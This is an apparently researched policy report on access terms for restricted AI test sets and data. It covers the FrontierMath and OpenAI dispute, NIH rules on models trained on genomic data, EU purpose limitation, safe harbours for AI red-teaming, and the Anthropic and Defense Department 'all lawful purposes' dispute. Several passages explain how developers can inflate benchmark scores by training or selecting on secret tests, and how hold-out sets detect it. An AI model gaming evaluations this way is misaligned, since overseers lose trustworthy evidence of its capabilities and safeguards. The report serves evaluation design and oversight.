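OpenAI owned the material, so it was not a recipient with limited permission, and the restrictions on sharing that Epoch AI described applied to Epoch AI itself. OpenAI had the most to gain from training on the questions, but the only known limit on its use was a "verbal agreement that these materials will not be used in model training", which Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI mentioned in an online discussion. Epoch AI's formal statement doesn't mention this agreement. The people who wrote the questions, by contrast, had signed confidentiality agreements.

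An OpenAI employee denied any training on FrontierMath, writing that the company had not used its data "to guide the development of o1 or o3, at all" and had not trained on data derived from the benchmark. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he personally believed the score was legitimate, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before testing the model independently. These exchanges contain no evidence that OpenAI broke the promise.

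Epoch AI's explanations of its silence do not fully match. Besiroglu wrote that the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the funding source and OpenAI's access to the data. According to the formal statement, the agreement did not stop Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company had sponsored the work. Both can be true if Epoch AI could mention a sponsor but not name it. Epoch AI accepted that it should have been more open and promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part.

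Several critics urged Epoch AI to get OpenAI's promise not to train on the data in writing. One contributing mathematician doubted that this would help much, because outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had complied and developers often train on data without noticing. Another participant answered that breaking a written promise would carry a greater legal risk if a whistleblower came forward. Writing the promise down would also have required both sides to decide what counted as training.

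OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark after the dispute, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page, updated in June 2026. The benchmark now has 338 problems, 12 of them public. In the June update, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the previous version. Some of these errors may have survived because the problems were secret and few outsiders could check them.

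### What a promise not to train covers

A developer can use a test in at least three ways. Training on it means using the questions or answers to change the model's weights. Selecting with it means running several versions of a model through the test and keeping the one that does best. Measuring with it means testing a finished model and reporting the score, without changing anything afterward.

Choosing the version of a model that scores best on a test can inflate the reported score, even if no version trained on the test questions. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each of which would solve 25% of all problems of this kind. On a test of 300 problems, each version's score varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 300), or 2.5 percentage points. If the scores were independent, the best of the 20 would on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above 25%,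 so the developer would report nearly 30%. The real effect would be smaller, because versions of the same model tend to succeed on the same problems.

If some versions really are better at mathematics, the developer can also use the test to find them and to see which training methods to pursue. Some critics of the FrontierMath arrangement cared more about this than about honest scores. They had seen the benchmark as a warning system for dangerous progress, and thought a company that could run it at will could use it to speed up that progress. A defender replied that any company could learn something from published scores, and that the benefit of informing the public probably outweighed the acceleration. However, frequent private testing is more useful to a developer than one published score per model.

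The reported promise was that OpenAI would not use the materials "in model training". How far that wording extends depends on the use.

| What the developer does | Does the promise rule it out? |
|---|---|
| Updates the weights on the problems or solutions | Yes |
| Commissions close imitations of the problems and trains on those | Unclear, because the original problems shape the training data but are not part of it |
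| Uses the written solutions to improve an automatic grader, which then scores the model during training | Unclear |
| Compares versions of a model and keeps the best | Probably not |
| Tests a finished model and reports the score | No |

The promise covered future use of the data but mentioned only training. The OpenAI employee's denial was broader, because not using the data to "guide" development would exclude selection and probably imitation too. However, it applied only to the past development of o1 and o3. Neither statement ruled out using FrontierMath to choose between versions of a later model.

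For a secret test, a better clause would permit measurement on finished models, limit the number of runs, and prohibit the developer from using the questions, solutions or scores to choose between versions. The same clause would be a mistake for most safety tests. *BioTIER* is meant for developers to use before release, while they can still fix any problems it reveals. Wintermute and colleagues want developers to use their benchmark to calibrate how often a model refuses. A developer that does so will adjust the model until the score looks right, so the final score is no longer independent evidence that the safeguards work. Splitting the test would solve this, because the developer could tune the model on one part and the provider could measure it on another.

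### Keeping some questions back

To create a hold-out set, the provider keeps back questions similar in difficulty to those the developer has seen, then compares the model's scores on the two sets. If the model does much worse on the held-back questions, it has probably learned the test instead of the subject. This method works even if someone has retyped the questions, whereas a canary string (a unique marker placed in files so that training on them can be detected later) protects only copies that still contain the marker.

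The FrontierMath hold-out set had some weaknesses as a check on o3. Besiroglu's first account implied that the set already existed, but Glazer said Epoch AI was still developing it, and the formal statement described a 50-problem set that was not quite finished. OpenAI would own these problems too and receive the questions, but not the solutions. Withholding the solutions protects the set less once a developer's staff or models can work them out.

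Fifty held-back problems are also too few to reveal modest cheating. For a model that scores about 25%, the difference between its scores on 250 known problems and 50 held-back ones has a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points, so the gap would have to reach about 13 points to stand out clearly from chance. A hold-out set can correct for lucky selection, but not for a developer's use of the test to find better training methods, because a model that has really improved also does better on unseen questions.

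Hazardous tests need the same protection. *BioTIER* acknowledges that giving developers access creates the potential for "benchmark-aware training", and its creators maintained a hold-out set to detect it. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of correct refusals rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, which *BioTIER* attributes to changes in Google's safeguards after release. Nothing suggests that Google tuned the model to the test, but such tuning would also raise the published score. Only prompts that the developer had never seen could show whether the model had become more careful in general.

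Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of unsolved problems that have resisted serious attempts by mathematicians and whose solutions a computer can verify. No answer key exists at the start, so none can leak, and the provider does not need a company to promise how it will treat one. The approach works only for questions with answers that a program can check, and each problem loses its value as a test once someone publishes a solution. It would be a very bad way to test hazardous biology, because each success could create a new danger.

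### Whether a trained model inherits the restriction

A model trained on restricted data can memorise and reproduce parts of it. Unless the access agreement covers derivatives, the recipient can argue that the weights are free to share because they are not a copy of the data.

NIH closed that gap for human genomic data in March 2025. Researchers who want such data must describe their intended use, obtain approval and accept an agreement called the Data Use Certification. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classifies generative models developed from the data, including their parameters, as "Data Derivatives" under that agreement. Researchers may train such models if NIH has approved that use. They may share the models only with collaborators who are also approved users and may not keep them after the project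 closes, although they can apply to renew an expiring project.

NIH's wording is not entirely consistent. It first warns that "sharing, retaining, or training" generative models on the data may risk disclosure and therefore violates the ban on transfer. Later in the same notice, it lets approved users continue to develop models. The later passage is more specific and presumably prevails, but a researcher who read only the first would conclude that all training was forbidden.

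NIH intended the rule to last until it issued further guidance. NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (May 2025) asked for ways to prevent genomic data from leaking out of models while encouraging innovation. UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on British volunteers, has a similar concern about trained weights.

The main advantage of NIH's approach is that nobody has to prove that a particular model has memorised anything, which is difficult to establish and even harder to rule out. The drawback is that the same rules apply to a model that reveals nothing about any patient and to one that can reproduce a genome. Other scientists also cannot examine a published model unless they become approved users. The notice covers generative models, so the status of a classifier that only predicts a disease depends on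 the underlying agreement. The notice also doesn't mention a second model trained on a generative model's outputs.

If the terms for test data copied this rule, a developer could not release a model that had unlearned the contents of the WMDP-Bio forget corpora, because the model is a product of those corpora and would inherit their restrictions. Yet producing a safer model for release is a main reason to do unlearning research. A sensible clause for hazardous data would restrict models that have gained dangerous knowledge but not those that have lost it. *BioDisclose* partly achieves this by banning training that enhances capabilities, but its published policy does not specify what should happen to a model trained in breach of the ban.

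For secret questions, the terms should restrict the score more than the model. Downloading a model that has been exposed to FrontierMath questions harms nobody, but anyone who relies on its FrontierMath score may be misled. The useful term is a duty either to report the exposure or to withhold the score.

Hosting a trained model is a middle course between sharing it and deleting it, and NIH already allows something similar with imputation servers, though only in limited circumstances. An imputation server fills in missing parts of a person's genetic data by comparing the data with a reference panel built from many other people. Users upload their data and receive the results, but never get the panel. In a draft policy, NIH asked for comments on letting approved users run their own servers. These users would have to secure the server and protect it against attacks meant to extract the underlying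 data, and NIH or another federal agency would have to fund or operate it. A model trained on restricted data could be hosted on similar conditions, although its operator would face the same risk of someone recovering the data through carefully chosen queries.

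## When does a permitted-use clause become a catch-all?

A permitted-use clause is a catch-all if the provider cannot name a plausible use by an approved recipient that the clause excludes. Even if the provider can name one, the clause has much the same practical effect as a catch-all when no outsider could tell whether that use occurred, because the recipient then decides for itself whether it has complied.

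The excluded use has to be plausible for someone the provider would approve. Excluding terrorists doesn't count, because almost any wording does that, screening should already have kept them out, and the criminal law applies to them anyway. Likewise, "all lawful purposes", the wording the US military asked for, excludes only what the law already forbids. The outsider is anyone, other than the recipient, who has seen the relevant records, such as training logs, invoices or a published paper. Getting access to those records is a separate problem. A ban on training a model with the material passes because an outsider can tell from the logs whether it was broken, but a duty to use the material "responsibly" fails because two people could read the same logs and disagree.

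European privacy regulators arrived at a similar standard for personal data through the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, which then advised the EU on data protection. Its *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013) requires a purpose "detailed enough to determine what kind of processing is and is not included". The purpose must also be detailed enough for someone to assess whether the organisation has complied with the law.

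Whether a permitted-use clause becomes a catch-all depends partly on who the recipients are. "Non-commercial use" excludes most of a drug company's work but almost none of a charity's, so a provider who approves only charities gains little from including the restriction.

### Six requests under three clauses

In this invented example, a provider shares a set of dangerous biology questions, with answers, with an AI company's safety team, and the permitted-use clause is the only limit on how the team may use them. One version of the clause permits a single named project, measuring how often the company's models refuse the questions. A second permits "AI safety research", and a third permits "research, development and related purposes".

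| Request | One named project | "AI safety research" | "Research, development and related purposes" | Record that would show the use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure how often a model refuses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Test logs |
| Train a filter that blocks dangerous requests | No | Yes | Yes | Training logs |
| Train a general model on the material "for safety" | No | Arguable | Yes | Training logs, which do not show the motive |
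| Sell an evaluation service that uses the questions | No | Probably not | Yes | Contracts and invoices |
| Test whether a model can help plan an attack | No | Yes | Yes | Test logs |
| Print sample questions in a paper | No | Arguable | Yes | The paper |
| **Clearly admitted** | **1 of 6** | **3 of 6** | **6 of 6** | |

"Research, development and related purposes" is a catch-all here, even if the provider says that it excludes routine business operations. An AI company could describe almost any routine use of a list of virology questions as development.

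"AI safety research" is harder to classify. It probably excludes selling a service, which an invoice would reveal. But the provider of hazardous questions is likely to worry more about the third request. A company that trains a general model on the answers may sincerely believe that the model must recognise danger in order to refuse, but the training may also make the model better at virology. The logs would look the same whether the motive was safety or capability. The clause therefore restricts commercial use reasonably well but does little to reduce the hazard.

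The clause also permits testing whether a model can help with an attack, and it should, because safety teams routinely do this. But such testing is close to what a malicious user would do, and a purpose clause can't easily separate the two. The provider therefore has to rely on rules about who sees the results and where they go.

Limiting use to the named project excludes five requests, and existing records would reveal each one. It also excludes the filter, probably the use the provider would most like to see.

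### Words that widen a clause

How far "including but not limited to" widens a clause depends on the words before it. "Scientific research, including but not limited to testing and fine-tuning" permits only scientific research, with testing and fine-tuning as examples. "Purposes including but not limited to scientific research" permits any purpose. The difference in wording is small enough that a busy reader may miss it.

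In the EU's European Health Data Space Regulation, which governs the reuse of health records for research and other purposes, the main term limits the examples. The Regulation permits certain scientific research, "including" the training, testing and evaluation of algorithms. *D5.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on minimum categories and limitations* (Andacheh, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2026), which advises the authorities that will decide on applications, explains that "including" leaves the list of examples open, but that training an algorithm is not a purpose in itself. It has to serve scientific research with one of the health aims named in the Regulation. The guidance isn't binding, but this is the natural reading of the text.

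"Related purposes" has no obvious stopping point, because a recipient can apply it repeatedly. Building a filter is related to measuring refusals, training a model with the filter is related to building it, and selling the model is related to training it. The Working Party accepts one overall purpose for several connected operations, such as checking a claimant's identity and eligibility when processing a benefit claim. It warns against using a broad purpose to justify activities that are only remotely related to the original one. A drafter who wants some flexibility can write "necessary for" instead of "related to", as the Health Data Space Regulation does. The applicant must then explain why the permitted purpose can't be achieved without the proposed use.

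A clause that permits use for "internal business purposes" restricts who benefits from the material but hardly restricts what they do with it. It normally excludes reselling the material or running a service for outside customers, and an outsider could detect either. Almost any use inside the company qualifies, including training the next model if the company's business is building AI models. The phrase suits a provider who fears competition from resellers, but it is a poor choice for one who fears misuse or contamination.

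### How courts read general words after specific ones

Courts in common-law countries often assume that general words at the end of a list cover only things of the same kind as the listed items, a rule called *ejusdem generis*. In *Circuit City Stores v. Adams* (2001), the US Supreme Court interpreted an exemption in the federal arbitration statute for "seamen, railroad employees, or any other class of workers" in interstate or foreign commerce. Read literally, the last words could have covered nearly every employee in the country. The Court limited them to transport workers, so an employee of an electronics shop was not exempt.

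Under that approach, a permission for "benchmarking, red-teaming, interpretability studies and other research" might extend only to research that examines how models behave. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and interpretability is the study of a model's inner workings.) A bare permission for "research" contains no list from which a court could infer a limit. A provider can therefore narrow a general word by putting well-chosen examples before it.

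Adding "including but not limited to" can stop a court from limiting general words to things that resemble the listed items. In *Cooper Distributing v. Amana Refrigeration* (1995), a dispute over a distribution contract, a US federal appeals court declined to apply that limit because the phrase plainly expressed a contrary intention. English judges have also given general words in commercial contracts their full meaning. In *Chandris v Isbrandtsen-Moller* (1951), a contract to hire a ship excluded "acids, explosives, arms, ammunition or other dangerous cargo". The charterer loaded turpentine, and the judge held that it was dangerous cargo whether or not it resembled the listed items.

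The wide reading in *Chandris* helped the shipowner because the words were part of a prohibition, but the same approach to a permission helps the recipient. A court may also resolve a real ambiguity against the party that drafted the contract, which is usually the provider. Courts tend to do this only when other methods of interpretation have failed, and results vary between jurisdictions. Still, a provider who leaves "related purposes" undefined has little reason to expect a court to define it narrowly later.

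### Purpose limitation in EU law

EU data protection law requires an organisation that collects personal data to specify its purposes no later than the moment of collection, and it may not later use the data in a way "incompatible" with them. According to the Working Party, an organisation that states its purpose badly doesn't become free to use the data as it likes. Regulators have to reconstruct the actual purpose from the facts and from what the people concerned could reasonably expect. A vague purpose usually harms the people whose data was collected, who had no part in writing it.

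The Working Party's opinion lists "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research" as phrases that are usually too vague without more detail. The opinion interpreted a 1995 directive that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has since replaced, but regulators still take this view. *The GDPR fundamental principles*, guidance from the Swedish data protection authority (IMY), gives nearly the same examples and calls them "far too broad".

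The amount of detail needed depends on the setting. The Working Party describes a boutique that posts a paper catalogue to 200 customers, and considers a simple statement of that purpose sufficient. A large online retailer that profiles its customers across Europe has to explain how it uses the data and disclose the criteria behind its decisions. The Working Party also thinks that a detailed but legalistic statement can be counter-productive if it consists mainly of disclaimers.

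The ban on incompatible use also allows some flexibility, because a new purpose is not automatically forbidden. The organisation has to consider how closely the new purpose relates to the original one, what people would expect, how sensitive the data are and what safeguards apply. In one of the Working Party's examples, a company installs a security camera at its entrance and then uses the footage to show that a receptionist keeps leaving her desk. That use is probably incompatible, because a sign told people that the camera was there for security. Keeping security-clearance certificates so that auditors can check the clearance procedure is more likely to be compatible.

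An access agreement could use the same method by stating a specific purpose and the criteria for deciding on new ones. The provider would have to write these into the agreement, because purpose limitation applies only to personal data. It does not cover a secret mathematics problem or model weights that contain no personal data.

### Two laws that define research purposes

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires the largest online platforms to give data to vetted researchers for a "sole purpose". The research must contribute to detecting, identifying and understanding "systemic risks" in the EU, and to assessing what platforms do to reduce them.

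How strictly "sole purpose" limits use depends on what counts as a systemic risk. The law firm Hogan Lovells, describing concerns in the industry, asks what the term means beyond the literal wording of Article 34. That article covers illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children, among other things. A linguist's study of new slang would probably fall outside it unless the study tracked, for example, slang used to harass teenagers.

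The application narrows the general purpose, because a national regulator grants vetted status only "for the specific research referred to in the application". Applicants must show that they need the data for the period they request, that they are independent of commercial interests, and that the work will serve the statutory purpose. They must also disclose their funding and commit to publishing the results free of charge. If a researcher stops meeting the conditions, the regulator can end access after giving them a chance to respond. For publicly accessible platform data, Article 40 keeps the general purpose but doesn't require vetting by the regulator or affiliation with a research organisation.

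The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the technical conditions and procedures for sharing data with vetted researchers. Although the purpose is clear, *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that significant legal, technical and organisational barriers still hinder research under the Act.

The Health Data Space Regulation combines a closed list of permitted purposes, an open list of bans and an individual permit. Article 53 lists six purposes: public and occupational health, policymaking and regulation, official statistics, education in health or care, scientific research, and the improvement of care. Only public bodies, or others acting for them, may rely on the first three. Article 54 requires users to keep to the purposes in their own permit and bans particular uses, including marketing,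 discriminatory decisions and the development of harmful products. Andacheh and colleagues point out that because Article 53 is exhaustive, any other use is prohibited even if Article 54 doesn't mention it.

The scientific research purpose is still very broad. It includes "development and innovation activities for products or services", which alone would be close to a catch-all for a technology company. But the Regulation also requires the research to relate to health or care and to aim to benefit people such as patients and health professionals. The research must also either contribute to public health or to assessments of health technology, or ensure high quality and safety in care, medicines or devices.

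Andacheh and colleagues give the example of a drug company to show what this excludes. The company may not use prescription records to find hospitals where doctors rarely prescribe its product and then market to them, but it may use the same kind of records to study how treatment varies in order to improve or develop a medicine. The applicant and the kind of data are the same in both cases, so the decision depends on what the company will do with the results.

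They want officials to rely on evidence rather than a ticked box, and their suggestions include a study protocol, advance registration of the study, a competitive grant, ethics committee approval and a data management plan. They admit that the limits of "scientific research" remain uncertain, for instance when a project mainly trains an existing AI system and adds little new knowledge. They also doubt that officials can assess whether something is research without judging its quality.

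The same product can fall under different purposes at different stages. In another of their examples, a developer builds a tool for predicting patients' outcomes under the scientific research purpose. Once the tool is in use, the developer can apply for new data to update it, this time under the purpose of improving care. UK Biobank, by contrast, uses a single general phrase, "health-related research in the public interest".

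The authorities must publish applications when they arrive, and permits and refusals within 30 working days. Users must normally publish their results within 18 months of finishing. A journalist or patient group can then check the published work against the approved purpose, but they would miss a use that left no published trace. Most of the rules on reuse apply only from March 2029, so it is too early to know how strictly officials will read them.

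### Purposes as computer codes

The Data Use Ontology uses standard codes instead of sentences to describe permitted uses. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international standards body, maintains it for genetic and other biomedical data. A custodian labels each dataset with one main permission code. The broadest codes are "no restriction" and "general research use". A narrower code covers health, medical or biomedical research but excludes the study of ancestry, and a still narrower one covers research on a named disease.

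The custodian can then add modifiers. Some require ethics approval or publication of the results, and others limit use to non-commercial work, particular users or an approved project. Another prohibits research to develop general methods, such as software or algorithms. This would exclude much model training, although a team studying a disease could argue that its model is a tool for that study.

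If a researcher describes a project in the same codes, software can compare the request with the permission. A dataset permitted for diabetes research would match a study of type 1 diabetes, which the system's disease classification lists as a form of diabetes, but not a study of asthma. Using the codes saves time and makes two custodians more likely to mean the same thing by the same permission.

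The codes make it easy to see how broad a clause is, but they don't narrow it. If a custodian chooses "general research use", the software will approve nearly every research project. It checks the purpose the applicant declares, so it can't detect a false declaration or a project that changes later. Similar codes would still help with AI test sets, where providers now use phrases like "legitimate model evaluation". Separate codes for measuring finished models, choosing between versions, training safeguards and training general models would force providers to decide which of these uses they allow.

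### The case for broad purposes

A researcher often can't name the most valuable use of restricted material in advance. Someone who receives model weights to study refusals may discover a way to detect tampering, and under a clause limited to the original project they would have to stop and ask permission to pursue it. The Working Party, which generally favours specific purposes, accepts that data may prove useful in ways nobody specified at the start. Andacheh and colleagues note that basic research may benefit society only in the longer run. The loss from a narrow clause is also easy to overlook, because nobody records the experiments that researchers didn't propose.

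A provider can tell the researcher to request an amendment, but approval takes time. Under the Health Data Space Regulation, an authority normally has three months to decide on an application, or two if a public body applies for one of the reserved purposes. The organisation holding the data then has up to three months to give them to the authority, which can extend this by another three. An ordinary applicant could therefore wait six months, or nine with the extension, before the data reach the authority. AI developers may replace a model within that time, which would make testing the old one much less valuable.

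Narrow purposes also give a company power over its critics, because a developer that must approve each project can refuse or ignore one that is likely to embarrass it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven AI companies and found that terms of service commonly banned the methods that independent testers use, such as jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). Some companies ran access programmes for researchers but often didn't tell applicants that they had been rejected, and researchers without contacts at a company might hear nothing.

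According to Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney did so most often. Without warning or explanation, it repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted work. Other researchers reported that they avoided sensitive topics or shared their findings only with close contacts.

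Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that those reports came from informal conversations among people who had chosen to do safety research. The sample leaves out anyone who gave up before starting, so it can't show how many others were put off. The evidence also concerns hosted models, where the company can close an account. Downloadable weights reduce that risk, which Longpre and colleagues say made Meta's Llama models popular with testers. However, Llama 2's licence ended access for anyone who used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation.

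In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for better protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by several of the same researchers, repeated the finding that none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection to outside testers.

These are good arguments against restricting independent testing to narrow purposes, particularly when the provider has an interest in the result. They are less persuasive for uses that benefit the recipient but put someone else at risk. For example, a safety researcher who needs freedom to probe a model does not usually need permission to sell access to it.

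### Wide purposes with conditions on conduct

A safe harbour protects people from penalties if they follow certain rules. Software companies have long offered them to security researchers who look for flaws in good faith. Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies extend the idea to research on any model behaviour that their usage policies prohibit, including hate speech and misinformation. In a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue. In a technical one, it promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and to reinstate those it has penalised wrongly.

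The permitted purpose is very wide, and most of the limits concern conduct. Researchers may test only the systems the company has put in scope, and they must report flaws promptly. They must keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if releasing them would be illegal. They may not disrupt systems, harm users or intentionally access other people's data. If they come across such data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies. An outsider could check most of this from emails, logs and publication dates without deciding what counts as "research".

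Someone still has to decide whether a researcher is acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues considered it essential that the company not decide this at its "sole discretion", a right Meta and Anthropic had reserved in their existing policies. They suggested that universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance, or that companies could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. They also recognised that a company can waive only its own claims. A promise not to sue doesn't protect a researcher from prosecution if generating a particular image is a crime.

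OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the scope somewhat ambiguous. HackerOne, which connects organisations with outside security testers, later published a standard *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. It protects people who, in good faith, test an AI system for weaknesses or unintended outcomes, or who investigate and fix them. An organisation that adopts the statement exempts such work, "on a limited basis", from any conflicting restriction in its terms of service.

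HackerOne's wording closely follows a definition of security research that the US Department of Justice adopted in 2022. That definition required that access be "solely" for good-faith work on security flaws. HackerOne leaves out "solely" and covers unintended outcomes as well as security flaws, so a study of whether a chatbot gives worse advice to women than to men would qualify even though it involves no hacking.

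HackerOne's conditions are about conduct. Researchers must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use what they learn "primarily" to promote the safety or security of the system or its users. Withholding findings until someone pays, taking sensitive data unnecessarily and copying an AI system to build a competing product may all fall outside the definition. A tester or a judge could recognise these fairly easily. The word "primarily" is less useful because someone has to weigh motives to apply it. HackerOne also doesn't say who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith, the point Longpre and colleagues cared about most.

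A provider of restricted material could borrow this structure. In the illustration, the clause might permit "good-faith research into the safety of AI models" but prohibit recipients from training general-purpose models on the questions, publishing them or selling services that use them. It would define a filter as a model that only decides whether to block a request, so that recipients could still train one. This clause would clearly allow three of the six requests and exclude the other three, and the company's records would show whether it had done any of them. The clause would clearly allow at least as many requests as "AI safety research" does, without leaving any in doubt.

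A safe harbour carries more risk for hazardous material than for the hosted models it was designed for. Under a safe harbour, the provider judges researchers by what they have done, which is reasonable when millions of people can already use the system and it is better to find flaws than to leave them alone. But if a recipient leaks a dangerous protocol, nobody can retrieve it, even if the rule against leaking was very clear. For the most dangerous weights and test sets, a provider has good reason to require advance approval of each project, even though this will delay or prevent some useful research.

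## What happened when the US military asked for "all lawful purposes"?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its Claude models for "all lawful purposes". The dispute concerns a company supplying a model to a government customer, not a researcher downloading weights or test questions, but it is the clearest public fight over a catch-all clause. The lawsuits that followed put both sides' emails and draft terms into a court record.

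The arrangement resembled a download in that the department used Claude Gov, a special version of Claude, on systems that Anthropic could not see into. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not read the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it was in place. A monitor gave each prompt a risk score, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores.

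### From contract to blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military work was looser than its commercial one, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The administration accepted Anthropic's restrictions when it awarded the contract, as Rosen points out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, a commentary for the University of Oxford.

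In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision, which extended the demand to other suppliers. The wording varies across documents ("all" or "any", "uses" or "purposes"), apparently with no difference in meaning.

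At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He threatened that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since designating the company a risk implies that it endangers national security, while compelling it to supply Claude implies that it is essential. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

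At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave heavy users such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Amodei, sent him updated contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

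A supply-chain-risk designation lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. One of the two laws the department used defines the risk as an "adversary" sabotaging or subverting such a system. As of September 2026, Anthropic was the only American company ever to receive the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the California case, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

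### Two lawsuits with opposite results

On 9 March, Anthropic challenged the department's use of each law in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims. In Washington, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation, under section 4713 of Title 41, and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

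| Question | California district court, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
|---|---|---|
| Which measures did it review? | Section 3252 designation; Trump's and Hegseth's orders | Section 4713 designation |
| Did Claude pose a risk that the law covers? | No | Yes |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get fair notice? | No | Yes |
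| Result | The judge set aside the designation and blocked the orders | The designation stands |

The courts disagreed most about motive. Lin noted that the restrictions had been in place for two years and that the department's records contained no mention of a supply-chain risk until the negotiations became public. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the department had acted because of the contract term. The court's April order had already called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in September, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing.

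Neither case is over. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against the March injunction was still open in October. Going into December 2026, the section 4713 designation apparently remained in force and the section 3252 designation did not.

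### What the courts did not decide

Neither ruling settles whether a supplier may insist on the two exclusions, exactly what they cover, or whether the department ever breached them. Anthropic says neither lawsuit seeks to force the government to contract with it, according to Newsday. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI supplier. Neither court had to decide whether the government can force a company to accept "all lawful uses", because Hegseth chose the designation rather than the Defense Production Act.

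The D.C. Circuit's ruling could still affect what terms suppliers are willing to ask for. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the decision leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. That worry is reasonable, but Stanciuc reports that, besides the refusal, the majority also cited restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested.

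Those built-in restrictions are separate from the contract, which sets what the customer may do with a model. Training largely determines what the model will do when asked, so if Anthropic had signed, Claude would have kept refusing the same requests until Anthropic supplied a different model. The government's lawyers conceded something similar in California, writing that the department feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin took this to mean that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation simply by accepting the terms. It also means that the catch-all clause would not have removed the danger the department cited as its reason for acting.

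### Should the law be the only limit?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He argued that the law and elected leaders, not an unelected company, should decide what the armed forces do. The D.C. Circuit majority agreed to the extent that it left the president and the defense secretary to decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

Michael testified that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its exclusions. In combat, people could die because of the delay, and a company executive would be deciding whether an operation went ahead. Commanders could at least plan around a fixed rule. But the exception would have loosened a prohibition that otherwise applied in full, and the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought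 any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

The argument from democratic authority gives the department a good reason to reject a product that comes with conditions, but it doesn't show that a company has to sell the product without them. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Hegseth said it had many to choose from. The department could have ended the contract and kept full control over its operations.

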